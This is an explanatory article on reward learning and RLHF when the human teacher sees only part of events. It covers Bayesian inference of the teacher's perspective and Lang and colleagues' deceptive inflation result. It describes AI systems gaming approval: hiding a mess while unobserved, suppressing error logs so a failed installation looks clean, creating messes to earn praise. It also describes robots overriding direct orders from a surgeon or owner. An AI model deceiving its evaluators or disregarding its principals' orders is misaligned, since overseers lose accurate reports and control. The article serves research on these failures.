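# Inferring a Teacher's Perspective in Order to Interpret Feedback

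## Why feedback depends on what the teacher saw

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which an artificial system estimates what a person wants from what the person does. Engineers use it when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, nobody has a good formula for a clean table in terms of a robot's sensor readings. The system is called the learner, and the person is called the teacher. Feedback is any signal by which the teacher judges behaviour, such as a button press, a rating or a choice between two recordings. The learner uses this feedback to estimate a reward function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the teacher wants that outcome.

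Teachers give feedback based on what they saw and believed, which can differ from what happened. Most reward learning ignores this difference and assumes the teacher saw and understood everything. Some learners instead estimate the teacher's perspective (what the teacher could see from their position and what they came to believe as a result) and use it to interpret the feedback.

### Choosing between two recordings

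The best-known form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems whose developers use it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple version. An agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, acts, and software selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person watches both clips and marks one as better, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network learns to estimate rewards so that the clips people preferred tend to get higher totals, while the agent learns to score well on those estimates. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. The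 learned reward function scores the rest, so a mistake in interpreting the judgements affects much more than the clips people watched.

To get from choices to numbers, the learner needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which a person picks the better option more often the larger the difference in value, but not always. For two recordings a and b:

P(teacher prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(a) − G(b))))

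Here G is the return, the total reward over the recording, and β measures how consistently the teacher picks the better option. When β is 1, the teacher prefers option a 50% of the time if the returns are equal, 73% if a is ahead by 1, and 95% if a is ahead by 3. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that the teacher chooses at random when β is zero and always picks the better option in the limit as β goes to infinity. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice is to fix β at a single value that represents the overall noisiness of the feedback.

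Button presses can be interpreted the same way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a press of "good" as a choice of what the robot did over what the teacher had expected it to do.

Inverting the formula shows that if teachers prefer a with probability p, the difference in returns is ln(p / (1 − p)) / β. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that unlimited comparisons by teachers who see everything determine the return of every possible sequence of events up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best, so in that case the learner has all the information it needs.

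When teachers see only part of what happened, the learner can still calculate a difference in returns from their choices, but the result may be wrong. Suppose two recordings show equally clean floors, but in one of them the robot breaks a cup out of shot. Teachers will pick each recording about half of the time. With p at 0.5, the calculated difference in returns is zero, so the learner concludes that breaking the cup did not lower the return.

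### Between the event and the button

A robot sweeps the living room while its owner, who is also its teacher, sits in an armchair. Behind the sofa, the broom knocks over a cup, which breaks, and the robot keeps sweeping. When the robot finishes the floor, the owner presses "good".

To interpret that press, a learner may need to know four things. The first is what the teacher could see, since the sofa may have blocked the line of sight to the cup. The second is how things looked from the armchair. A white shard on a pale rug, half in shadow, can pass for a scrap of paper even when nothing stands in front of it. Camera images can also be misread. Lang and colleagues mention a case in which evaluators misinterpreted the movements of a simulated robot hand. The third is what the teacher concluded about the world. People draw conclusions from what they don't see as well as from what they do,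 and an owner who notices no shards might assume that nothing broke, or might know this robot and have doubts. The fourth is what the teacher wanted, which is the only one the learner was originally trying to find out.

Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism*, build this kind of interpretation into the definition of the learner's task. The learner should treat a button press as evidence about what the teacher wants, just like a facial expression or a remark, and not simply try to collect as many "good" presses as it can. The feedback depends on the teacher's best guess about the state of the world and what the learner did, which they call the "teacher world model". They include how things looked to the teacher in the step from the world to this guess, but it is useful to treat appearance separately, because an object can be in view without being recognisable. Their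 formalism also allows the teacher to have wishes about the guess itself. A householder may want the dust gone, or may want to believe that it is gone, and a robot that sweeps it under the rug satisfies only the second wish.

### The broken cup in numbers

Suppose that before the press, the learner assigns probability 0.5 to the teacher caring about the cup and 0.5 to the teacher caring only about the floor. A teacher who cares about the cup and saw it break presses "good" with probability 0.1. In every other case, the probability of pressing "good" is 0.9.

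The choice formula gives these figures under suitable assumptions. With β at 1, a clean floor that beats the teacher's expectations by 2.2 yields "good" with probability 0.9. If the teacher values the cup at 4.4, the same sweep with a breakage falls 2.2 short of expectations, and the probability drops to 0.1. A teacher who cares about the cup but doesn't know it broke still rates the sweep 2.2 above expectations, because people respond to the return they believe in. A separate theory covers choice under beliefs about hidden events.

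If the teacher certainly saw the cup break, Bayes' rule gives "cares" a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and "only the floor" a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that the teacher cares is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10.

If the probability that the teacher saw it was 0.5, a teacher who cares presses "good" with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The weights are now 0.25 and 0.45, so the probability that the teacher cares is 0.25 / 0.70, or about 0.36. If the teacher certainly did not see it, both hypotheses predict "good" with probability 0.9, so the press leaves their probabilities unchanged.

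| Probability that the teacher saw the breakage | Probability of "good" if the teacher cares | Probability of "good" if only the floor matters | Probability that the teacher cares, after "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, where the chance of seeing is one half, there are four possibilities for the teacher, each with a starting probability of 0.25. After "good", the probability that the teacher cares and saw drops to about 0.04. The other three possibilities (cares but missed it, saw it but doesn't care, missed it and doesn't care) rise to about 0.32 each. So the press also lowers the probability that the teacher saw, from 0.5 to 0.36. Because a single press depends on both what the teacher wants and what the teacher saw, evidence about either one, such as where the teacher was looking or how the teacher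 reacted in past tasks, helps to infer the other.

### Why the error is confident

One might hope that a blocked view just adds some noise, of the sort that more feedback averages out. It doesn't.

Suppose the teacher cares about cups but can never see behind the sofa, and the robot breaks a cup there on ten separate days. The teacher will press "good" on about nine of them. A learner that assumes the teacher has a full view divides the odds that the teacher cares by 9 for every "good" and multiplies them by 9 for every "bad". After nine "good" presses and one "bad", it puts those odds at about 1 to 43 million, even though the teacher does care. The learner can't detect this error from the feedback, because a teacher who cares only about the floor would also press "good" nine times in ten.

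By contrast, a teacher who sees everything but sometimes hits the wrong button presses "bad" on about nine of the ten days, and the same arithmetic favours the truth by 43 million to 1. These slips cancel out because they go in both directions, whereas the blocked view biases the feedback the same way every day. Christiano and colleagues allow for slips by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, which pulls every predicted probability towards one half without changing the order of the options.

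Lowering β to make the learner trust the teacher less overall only slows the change in the odds. If the learner uses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the ten presses still bring the odds to about 1 to 880, and further presses continue to shift them.

A rough guess about the view can also mislead the learner. If the learner assumes a fresh one-half chance that the teacher sees on each of the ten days, when the true chance is zero, it ends up with a probability of about 0.02 that the teacher cares. If it instead treats the armchair's view behind the sofa as unknown but the same every day, the probability settles near one third. A learner that knows the view is blocked correctly stays at 0.50, however many presses it receives. Getting the perspective right prevents a false conclusion, but the learner still needs other evidence about cups to find out what the teacher wants.

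Teachers can miss a difference between two options even when nothing physically blocks their view. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses teachers who could in principle find the relevant difference but have limited time and attention to spend on it. A comparison can be hard because the options are close in value, or because the difference, though possibly large, takes a lot of time or attention to notice. Both produce choices near 50–50, so the standard formula gives a small difference in value in either case.

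Xing's model gives each comparison its own multiplier for how visible the difference is, and these multipliers can reverse a ranking. In one example, the true order of three items, from best to worst, is A, B, C. Teachers choose the better item more often than not in every pair, but the multiplier for B against C is ten times the one for A against C. B therefore seems to beat C by a wide margin, while A seems barely better than C. Standard fitting treats these margins as differences in value and ranks B above A. More data of the same kind would not help, because the fit already uses the exact probabilities.

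This result is about a model, and how often real teachers behave that way is an empirical question. In human votes between language models on the Chatbot Arena website, Xing found cyclic patterns, beyond sampling noise, that no single reward function can reproduce. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but other things could too. The more general result, which may matter more here, is that without further assumptions, comparisons alone cannot separate what teachers value from what they notice and from their default habits of choice. To infer the teacher's view, a learner has to get at least some of its information from outside the choices.

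### Unseen, misunderstood, or meant kindly

In the cases so far, the teacher in the armchair either saw and understood the breakage or missed it. The teacher could also say "good" for other reasons.

A teacher can see the whole scene and still misinterpret it. For example, the owner might see the shards and think they came from a cup that the cat broke that morning. Pressing "good" then carries no information about cups, just as if the sofa had blocked the owner's view. A learner that checks only the line of sight will miss this, use the top row of the table, and arrive at a probability of 0.10 that the teacher cares. The learner should instead use the probability that the teacher knew the robot had broken the cup. Suppose the teacher certainly had the breakage in view but had a one-in-four chance of misinterpreting it. A teacher who cares then presses "good" with probability 0.3, and the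 probability that the teacher cares is 0.25.

An owner may also see the cup break, understand what happened, and care about the cup, but still press "good" to encourage a robot that has done badly all morning. Modelling what the teacher saw will not reveal that purpose, because the teacher saw and understood the event correctly.

People do seem to give positive feedback as encouragement. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, using only positive and negative messages sent with a mouse. On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Most participants leaned positive even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so good performance cannot be the reason. Participants could see the kitchen on the screen, so they are also unlikely to have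 been positive because a mistake was hidden from them. Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people were encouraging the robot, and several participants said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. The other is that people gave up on negative messages because the robot showed no immediate reaction to them. The study does not show which is correct.

Fifteen of the 18 teachers also used the button to reward a bowl or tray that was still empty on the shelf. There was nothing yet to praise, so they were apparently telling Sophie what to pick up next.

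A robot's looks may also affect the feedback it gets. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports a "potential trend" towards more positive feedback for a "cuter" robot, but this evidence is suggestive at best.

The learner should interpret "good" differently in these cases. If the sofa hid the cup, "good" is still decent evidence about the floor, which the teacher did see, and the learner should disregard it only as evidence about the cup. The same is true if the owner blamed the cat. If the owner was being encouraging, "good" is poor evidence about the floor too. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that a learner that can recognise encouragement, perhaps from the teacher's tone of voice, would do better even if it simply ignored it. The robot can also help distinguish encouragement from the other two cases by fetching the pieces and showing what it did. An owner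 who cares about the cup and had missed the breakage, or blamed the cat, will probably change the verdict. An owner who was being kind already knew what the robot had done and may well press "good" again.

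## A formal model of a learner that estimates the teacher's world model

Cederborg and Oudeyer set out a theory that treats every way of reading a teacher as a single problem of statistical inference. This includes experiments, such as when a robot fetches the pieces of a broken cup and observes how its owner reacts. The teacher's signals can be anything from button presses to recordings of brain activity, and the learner may not know how they depend on what the teacher wants. The theory starts with an idealised world and removes one simplification at a time, over seven steps. The fourth step introduces the teacher's limited view.

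### Wishes and signals in a fully visible world

In step one, teacher and learner both see the whole state of the world, s, and the action the learner took. A utility function, u*, represents what the teacher wants. It gives each action in each state a number that accounts for all future consequences. The learner cannot observe u*, but it knows in advance how probable each candidate function is. It also knows Ω, the rule that produces a signal, f, from a situation, the history of the interaction and a utility function. The rule can involve chance, as with a teacher who gives perfect demonstrations with probability 0.8 and acts at random the rest of the time.

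Each candidate for u* assigns a probability to the observed signal, so the learner can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about u*. It then picks the policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) with the highest expected utility. Success depends only on u*, so the signals have no value of their own.

Step two drops the assumption that the learner knows Ω. Teachers use buttons in different ways. A press of "good" could mean that the last action was better than the previous two, better than the previous seven, or close to the best the teacher has ever seen, and each reading predicts a different pattern of presses. Cederborg and Oudeyer call such a reading an interpretation hypothesis, a testable assumption about how the teacher's signals relate to what the teacher wants. The learner keeps a probability for every pair of a utility function and an interpretation, and updates the pairs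 together:

P(u and Ω, after f) ∝ P(u) × P(Ω) × P(f | situation, history, u, Ω)

The sign ∝ means the learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To get the probability of one utility function, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it.

Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its owner wants the cushions on the sofa or in the basket. It also doesn't know whether the owner presses "good" for a right result or only for an improvement on the day before. Each of the four combinations of goal and feedback rule starts with probability 0.25, and the owner follows whichever rule they use with probability 0.9. On Sunday the cushions are in the basket. The robot puts them on the sofa on both Monday and Tuesday, and the owner presses "good" on Monday and "bad" on Tuesday.

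If the learner assumes that "good" means a right result, the two presses cancel and the probability that the owner wants the cushions on the sofa stays at 0.5. A learner that keeps all four pairs does better because one pair predicts both presses. An owner who wants the cushions on the sofa and rewards improvement would make both presses with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.09 for each of the other pairs. The probability of that pair rises to 0.75, and the probability that the owner wants the cushions on the sofa rises to 0.83.

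The robot learned this by doing the same thing twice. In step three, the learner may choose such actions on purpose. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest repeating an action to tell whether a teacher rewards performance or progress.

### Putting the teacher's beliefs between the world and the signal

In step four, the teacher no longer sees everything. Feedback now depends on the teacher's world model, w, which the learner has to estimate from what it can observe about the teacher.

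| Symbol | Meaning | In the living room |
|---|---|---|
| s | The true state of the world | The cup lies broken behind the sofa |
| z | The learner's sensor readings of the teacher | A camera image of the owner in the armchair |
| w | The teacher's best guess about the world and what the learner did | The floor is clean and nothing broke |
| V | The map from z and s to w | Given where the owner is looking and where the sofa stands, the owner probably missed the breakage |
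| Ω | The rule that turns w, the history and the teacher's wishes into a signal | An owner who thinks the sweep went well presses "good" with probability 0.9 |

The important change is to the input of Ω, which used to be the true state and is now w. The learner puts the combined map, V followed by Ω, where Ω stood before. When it is unsure what the teacher believes, it can add up over the possibilities:

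P(f | s, z, u) = sum over w of P(w | s, z) × P(f | w, u)

The updating then goes ahead as in step two.

In the broken cup example, the learner again starts with a probability of 0.5 that the owner cares about the cup. This time a camera shows the owner facing away, so the learner puts the chance that the owner saw the breakage at 0.1. An owner who cares about the cup presses "good" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and an owner who cares only about the floor does so with probability 0.9. After "good", the probability that the owner cares about the cup is 0.82 / 1.72, or about 0.48. A learner that ignored the camera and assumed the owner saw everything would put this probability at 0.10.

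A "bad" press would have given the learner more information. The probability of that press is 0.18 if the owner cares and 0.10 if not, so seeing it would raise the probability that the owner cares to 0.64. It would also raise the probability that the owner saw the breakage from 0.1 to 0.36. Approval means little when the teacher probably missed the event, but a complaint is still informative because it suggests that the teacher noticed something.

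V has to return the teacher's belief, which depends on more than line of sight. An owner who is facing away may still hear the cup break, and a learner with only a camera will then underestimate what the owner knows. The belief also depends on what the teacher remembers. As written, V takes only the sensor readings and the state of the world, so the teacher's memories have to be included in one of these.

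A teacher's beliefs can also change after the event. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017), a survey of this kind of learner, describes a hypothetical robot that assists in an operation. The robot spots a complication before the surgeon does and deals with it, ignoring several spoken commands. The surgeon finds this disconcerting at the time but, after reviewing the operation, thinks the robot's decision was reasonable. The surgeon's commands during surgery, score straight afterwards and score after the review may all differ, even though the surgeon wanted the same thing throughout. A learner that leaves out w would have to treat these differences as inconsistency.

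*Communicative Learning* presents a separate formalism for teachers and students, in which each agent's mental representation includes its own beliefs, an estimate of its partner's beliefs, the common ground between them, and a "God's mind" that contains the actual facts. The estimate of the partner's beliefs plays much the same role as w. Step four has no counterpart to the common ground, which could matter in practice because an owner who thinks the robot already knows about the cup may not bother to complain.

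Step five limits the learner's view as well. The policy and the interpretation hypotheses now take the learner's sensor readings as input instead of the true state. Cederborg and Oudeyer think this changes very little in theory, though it lets feedback inform the learner about the world. Suppose the robot's camera missed the area behind the sofa, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to a breakage there. It knows that this owner cares about cups and had a clear view. If the owner presses "bad", the probability that something broke rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

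This model makes a puzzling button press harder to interpret because it allows more explanations. If the owner judges two apparently identical sweeps differently, the owner may have seen something the robot missed, the robot may have misread the verdict, or the sweeps may have differed in a way the robot doesn't represent.

### From known wishes to what the teacher saw

The learner can also use the same model to infer the owner's beliefs from the owner's wishes. Suppose the learner has learned from earlier tasks that the owner cares about cups, and the prior probability that the owner saw the breakage is 0.5. An owner who saw it presses "good" with probability 0.1, and an owner who missed it does so with probability 0.9. After "good", the probability that the owner missed the breakage is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

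Repeated feedback makes this much stronger. Ten presses misled a learner that assumed the owner could see all the breakages behind the sofa. If the learner instead already knows that the owner cares about breakages, and is unsure only whether someone in the armchair can see that spot, the same presses favour a blocked view by 43 million to 1. The presses can therefore mislead the learner or teach it something useful, depending on what it knew beforehand.

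Human learners face a similar problem. Shafto, Goodman and Frank point out in *Learning from others* that when people learn by observation, communication or teaching, their data are the result of other people's actions. A learner who knows what the other person was trying to do can therefore use those actions to infer what that person knew.

The figure of 0.9 is based on the assumption that the owner wasn't just being kind. If there is a one-in-five chance that the owner is just being kind, and would press "good" with probability 0.9 whatever happened, an owner who saw the breakage presses "good" with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The probability that the owner didn't see the breakage then drops to 0.78.

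Cederborg and Oudeyer deal with encouragement by modelling the teacher as a set of signal generators, each with its own triggers. One generator produces rewards for good performance. Another produces the strongest possible punishment, along with a surprised and angry face, when the robot breaks something. A third produces "good" presses when the robot has failed a lot and looks sad. The learner estimates which generator produced each press.

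### Learning from old feedback when the teacher could see

An engineer could write part of V by hand, using the positions of the teacher, the sofa and the cup. Cederborg and Oudeyer also sketch a way for the learner to improve its visibility estimates from its own records. The learner stores each past action with estimates of how highly the teacher rated it and how informed the teacher was. It computes the second estimate with a function from camera images to visibility, and it tries to improve this function.

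In the paper's example, 90% of the evaluations are correct, and the other 10% are wrong because the teacher can't see an object. The learner first learns the task from all of the evaluations, since with enough data it can find the right answer despite that much noise. It then uses what it has learned about the task to mark each past evaluation as accurate or inaccurate. It pairs each mark with the camera image from the same moment and fits a function that predicts the mark from the image, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem. In a new but similar task, where the learner doesn't yet know what the teacher wants, it can use this function to identify evaluations that may be inaccurate.

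Whether this works depends on where the errors occur. Suppose the owner never presses the wrong button, and a very clumsy robot breaks 100 cups, 90 in full view and ten behind the sofa. The owner objects to the 90 and approves the ten. The learner concludes from the objections that breaking cups is bad, so the ten approvals look like mistakes. In all ten images the sofa stands between the owner and the cup, which gives the learner enough evidence to discover that the sofa matters.

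Suppose instead that the robot sweeps 100 times and breaks a cup on ten of them, always behind the sofa. Again 90% of the evaluations are correct, but now every evaluation of a breakage is wrong. The learner concludes that breakages don't matter and marks the ten approvals as accurate. It then also concludes that the teacher can judge its work accurately from the armchair.

The overall error rate therefore isn't enough evidence. The learner also needs some cases where the teacher saw the kind of event they usually don't see, or other evidence about that kind of event, such as a remark or a demonstration. Its first guesses about what the teacher's evaluations mean must also be roughly right, and the camera images must contain some clue to what the teacher could see.

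Even when the method works, the function predicts accuracy, which is not quite the same as visibility. If the owner judges badly when tired, and tiredness shows on camera, the function may predict those errors too. This helps identify unreliable feedback, but not what the teacher believed.

The distinction affects what the learner can do with a doubtful evaluation. Cederborg and Oudeyer discuss a case, based on an experiment with the robot Leonardo, in which teacher and learner sit on opposite sides of a table and each has only a partial view of some coloured buttons. The learner could ignore the teacher's evaluation, make a smaller update, or treat it as a judgement of what the teacher saw. With the broken cup, only the last option lets the learner use the evidence about the floor without being misled about the cup, and it requires an estimate of w, not just a reliability score.

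### What an informed teacher would want

In step six the learner no longer knows in advance how common each kind of teacher is. Step seven removes the last idealisation, that the teacher has a utility function in their head. From then on, the mathematics describes only the learner's model of the teacher. An existing learning algorithm then counts as an interpretation hypothesis, because it rests on assumptions about what the teacher's behaviour means. Cederborg builds his survey on this idea. For example, a robot that imitates its teacher's every action would join a teacher who is eating sweets in front of the television, and might look for more efficient ways to damage its teeth.

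Without u*, success needs a new definition, and Cederborg and Oudeyer base theirs on the teacher's informed preferences. These are what a hypothetical, fully informed version of the teacher would judge best for the actual, uninformed teacher. The hypothetical version has learned everything that the actual teacher doesn't know or understand but would consider relevant to the learner's choice on becoming aware of it. For instance, an owner may be very happy with a clean apartment but would have objected on learning that the noise of the cleaning disturbed the neighbours.

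One of the paper's examples shows the reason for referring to the uninformed teacher. Steve expects Bill to break into his building and has bought an expensive security robot to catch him on film. A masked burglar arrives who is clearly much taller than Bill, and the robot hides and sends video. Steve thinks the burglar is Bill, so he orders the robot to move forward and film the burglar's face, and gives it strongly negative feedback for hiding. If Steve knew that the burglar was a stranger who would steal the robot on seeing it, he would probably want it to stay hidden.

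In a variant of the story, Steve will never find out that the burglar wasn't Bill unless the robot moves. Learning this might be worth more to Steve than the robot is. An informed Steve in the same situation would already know it and would care mainly about the robot, so what is best for the informed Steve could be wrong for the real one.

Teachers can also be mistaken about themselves. Cederborg describes a driving study in which some people drove aggressively but believed they drove defensively, and wanted an automated car to drive defensively. A car that copied their driving would not do what they wanted. He points out that the learner doesn't have to settle what "drive like me" means in such a case, because it can offer people a choice between specific ways of driving.

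Whether a missing fact is relevant depends on what the teacher wants. Dust under the rug matters to an owner who wants a clean apartment, but perhaps not to one who just wants it to look clean before the guests arrive.

### Interpreting approval or maximising it

The robot can find out which kind of owner it has, and this is where a learner that interprets evaluations differs from one that maximises them. Suppose each wish has a probability of 0.5. An owner who wants the apartment to be clean presses "good" with probability 0.1 after seeing the robot sweep dust under the rug. In every other case, the owner presses "good" with probability 0.9.

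If the robot does it while the owner isn't looking, it gets "good" with probability 0.9 but learns nothing about the owner's wish. If it does it while the owner is watching, the probability of "good" falls to 0.5, but either press leaves the robot 90% sure which wish the owner has. A robot that maximises approval will therefore wait until the owner looks away, while Cederborg and Oudeyer's learner will wait until the owner is watching.

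There are other ways to earn approval without doing what the teacher wants. If a teacher gives mostly positive feedback and stops once the robot has learned the task, a maximiser does best by learning slowly. Cederborg also describes a robot that secretly makes a mess to get praise for cleaning it up, and another that makes itself so unpleasant that a teacher who gives mostly negative feedback stops interacting with it. He suggests that designers ask whether they would count such tricks as successes. If not, they probably weren't trying to build a maximiser.

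Real feedback does create incentives of this kind. Cederborg reports an experiment in which an agent moved to a bad location and then returned to its starting point through a series of good actions. People tended to give more positive than negative feedback over the whole loop, so an agent that maximised approval could collect it by repeating the loop, which nobody watching wanted. The problem disappears if the agent treats each piece of feedback as a comment on its choice of action. An algorithm called Policy Shaping does this by making the agent more likely to choose an approved action in the same state and less likely to choose a disapproved one. It worked well with human teachers in a study that Cederborg co-wrote.

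A learner that interprets feedback correctly will still maximise it if the teacher is fully informed, judges absolute performance and never tires of pressing the button. Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore suggest that engineers could combine an ordinary maximiser with a system that checks for situations in which hiding something from the teacher would bring better feedback, and switches to different behaviour when it finds one.

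A learner with this much freedom to interpret feedback can also misuse it. The reasoning that lets a robot discount praise from an owner who missed the breakage could also let it discount a complaint from an owner it thinks has failed to understand. Steve's robot disobeys a direct order for this kind of reason. Cederborg discusses research showing that when a learner's model leaves out something the teacher cares about, the teacher can seem irrational and the learner tends to disregard orders too often. One proposed remedy is for the learner to obey more when it detects such a gap. But if it has misunderstood the order itself, it may do better to follow strange orders less often, so a learner that notices only that something is wrong won't know whether to obey more or less.

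### Limits of the formalism

Exact updating is rarely feasible. When the teacher's behaviour can vary in many ways, the sums over hypotheses become integrals that are impossible to compute in practice, and choosing the most informative action requires a triple integral. Cederborg and Oudeyer propose approximations in which the learner can keep a limited set of hypotheses, drop those that predict new feedback badly, and alternate between improving its estimate of the teacher's wishes and its estimate of how to interpret the feedback. A much cruder method counts how often each interpretation best predicted a signal and picks the one with the highest count.

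They report no experiments with any of these methods, and the 90% in their visibility example is only an illustration. Other people have built learners that fit parts of the scheme. Cederborg describes one that already knew what some of its teacher's words meant and worked out the rest while learning the task, and others that did something similar with recordings of brain activity. These systems support the idea of learning Ω and the task together, but they don't test V. He cites only one system that models how a particular person is misinformed, and calls the topic "severely under explored", as he and Oudeyer had three years earlier.

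Step four also assumes a shared ontology, meaning that the teacher and learner use the same concepts to describe the world. The owner can be wrong about whether the cup broke, but has to think in terms of cups and breakages. If the teacher's concepts differ from the learner's, the learner must first translate between them.

Some combinations of wishes and beliefs lead to identical feedback, as with the owner who can never see behind the sofa. There are proofs that a learner cannot always separate a teacher's wishes from the teacher's beliefs. Cederborg and Oudeyer advise the learner to weight these combinations by their prior probabilities and act on the weighted average.

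Knowing about the blocked view can still give the robot a reason to stay careful around cups. Suppose the cup is worth 4.4 to an owner who cares about it, and the robot's probability that the owner cares stays at 0.5. The robot should then treat breaking the cup as a loss of 2.2. A robot that wrongly assumes a full view would put the loss at 0.44 after one "good" press, and at almost nothing after the ten days of feedback.

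Informed preferences have no directly observable score. Cederborg and Oudeyer accept this because they think a neat score just moves the difficulty elsewhere. For example, a robot scored on minimising dust could get a perfect result by burning the building down. They treat the visibility of success as a matter of degree and suggest that researchers compare possible experiments on that basis. One could lift the rug, show the owner the dust and ask for a new verdict. That would reveal the opinion of a better-informed owner, though the owner might still not know other things.

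## What preferences reveal when the teacher sees only part of events

Cederborg and Oudeyer left open how much a learner can learn from a teacher with a limited view. Lang and colleagues answer this for one kind of feedback, choices between two recordings. They first examine what ordinary RLHF learns when the person sees only part of each recording. They then work out how much the choices could reveal if the learner knew exactly how the person fills in the gaps.

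The motivating example is language-model assistants. ChatGPT can read web pages that its user never sees, and the user still rates the answer thumbs up or thumbs down.

### Choosing by expected return

In this theory, the world passes through a sequence of states in a fixed number of steps. Each state has a reward, and these rewards add up to the return G. The agent sees every state, but the teacher, who here only judges, gets just an observation of each one, such as the lines a program writes to a log. Different sequences of states can produce the same observations.

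After seeing the observations o, the evaluator gives each possible state sequence s a probability, B(s | o). Lang and colleagues arrange these numbers in a belief matrix, B, with a row for every observation sequence and a column for every state sequence. Each row adds up to 1. Multiplying B by the list of returns gives one number per row, which is the return the evaluator expects after those observations:

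(B·G)(o) = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The evaluator then chooses by the usual formula, with these expected returns in place of the true ones.

The owner in the earlier example rates a clean sweep at 2.2 and a sweep with a breakage at −2.2. If the owner sees a clean floor but gives a hidden breakage a probability of 0.1, the owner rates the sweep at 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76. In Cederborg and Oudeyer's model, w is a single best guess, which here would be that nothing broke. B also includes the 0.1 probability of a breakage, which lowers the rating from 2.2 to 1.76.

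The probabilities in B can be arbitrarily unreasonable. An evaluator could derive them by Bayes' rule from prior beliefs about how the agent usually behaves, but the main results don't depend on that. The results do depend on people choosing according to the formula, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't. They call the assumption optimistic because they expect the problems to be at least as bad with real evaluators.

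### Why RLHF learns how things look

A standard learner knows nothing about B, so it mistakes differences in expected return for differences in true return. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers the following function instead of G, up to a constant:

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

O(s) is what the evaluator sees when s happens. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues write as J_obs, but the evaluator wants the policy with the highest average G, written J. The derivation assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. The problem also affects direct preference optimisation, which trains a system on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

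An evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its effects would be an exception. They could work out the correct average return without watching anything, so J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is zero when there is no such excess. A policy's average error of each kind is the average over the sequences it produces.

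Lang and colleagues use these averages to compare the policy that RLHF selects with the policy that is truly best for the evaluator. The selected policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J, which means that the agent gave up too much performance to inform the evaluator. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who has one hour a week with a supervisor. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on next steps. Using the full hour to describe the work would inform the supervisor better but leave no time for advice.

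The definition of deceptive inflation refers only to the evaluator's errors and to how good the policy looks, so the term doesn't imply that the agent intends to mislead anyone.

At least one of the two failures must appear if three conditions hold. Each state always produces the same observation, the truly best policy does not also maximise J_obs, and the selected policy is not also truly best. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

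J_obs − J = average overestimation error − average underestimation error

Going from the best policy to the selected one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation counts as deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also gone up. Less underestimation counts as overjustification, because J has also gone down.

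*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the result using each policy's evaluation error, J_obs − J, which is the amount by which evaluators overrate the policy. A worse policy can be selected over the best one only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the true return lost.

### Hiding a failed installation

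An assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only the log. After installing the driver, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. If a suppressed attempt fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the driver. The evaluator dislikes all failures, but hidden ones more than open ones, and the penalty r measures the difference.

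| What happens after the driver installs | True return | What the log shows | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops | 1 | Driver installed | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA fails, errors suppressed | −4 − r | Driver installed | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA fails, normal logging | −4 | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA installs, either way | 11 | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 |

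Here h is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log contains only the driver message. The expected return for that log is (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r), which simplifies to 1 − h(5 + r).

To see when RLHF selects suppression, compare the two ways of trying CUDA. If the installation succeeds, both look like 11. If it fails, normal logging looks like −4 and suppression looks like 1 − h(5 + r). So suppression looks better when

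1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means h < 5 / (5 + r)

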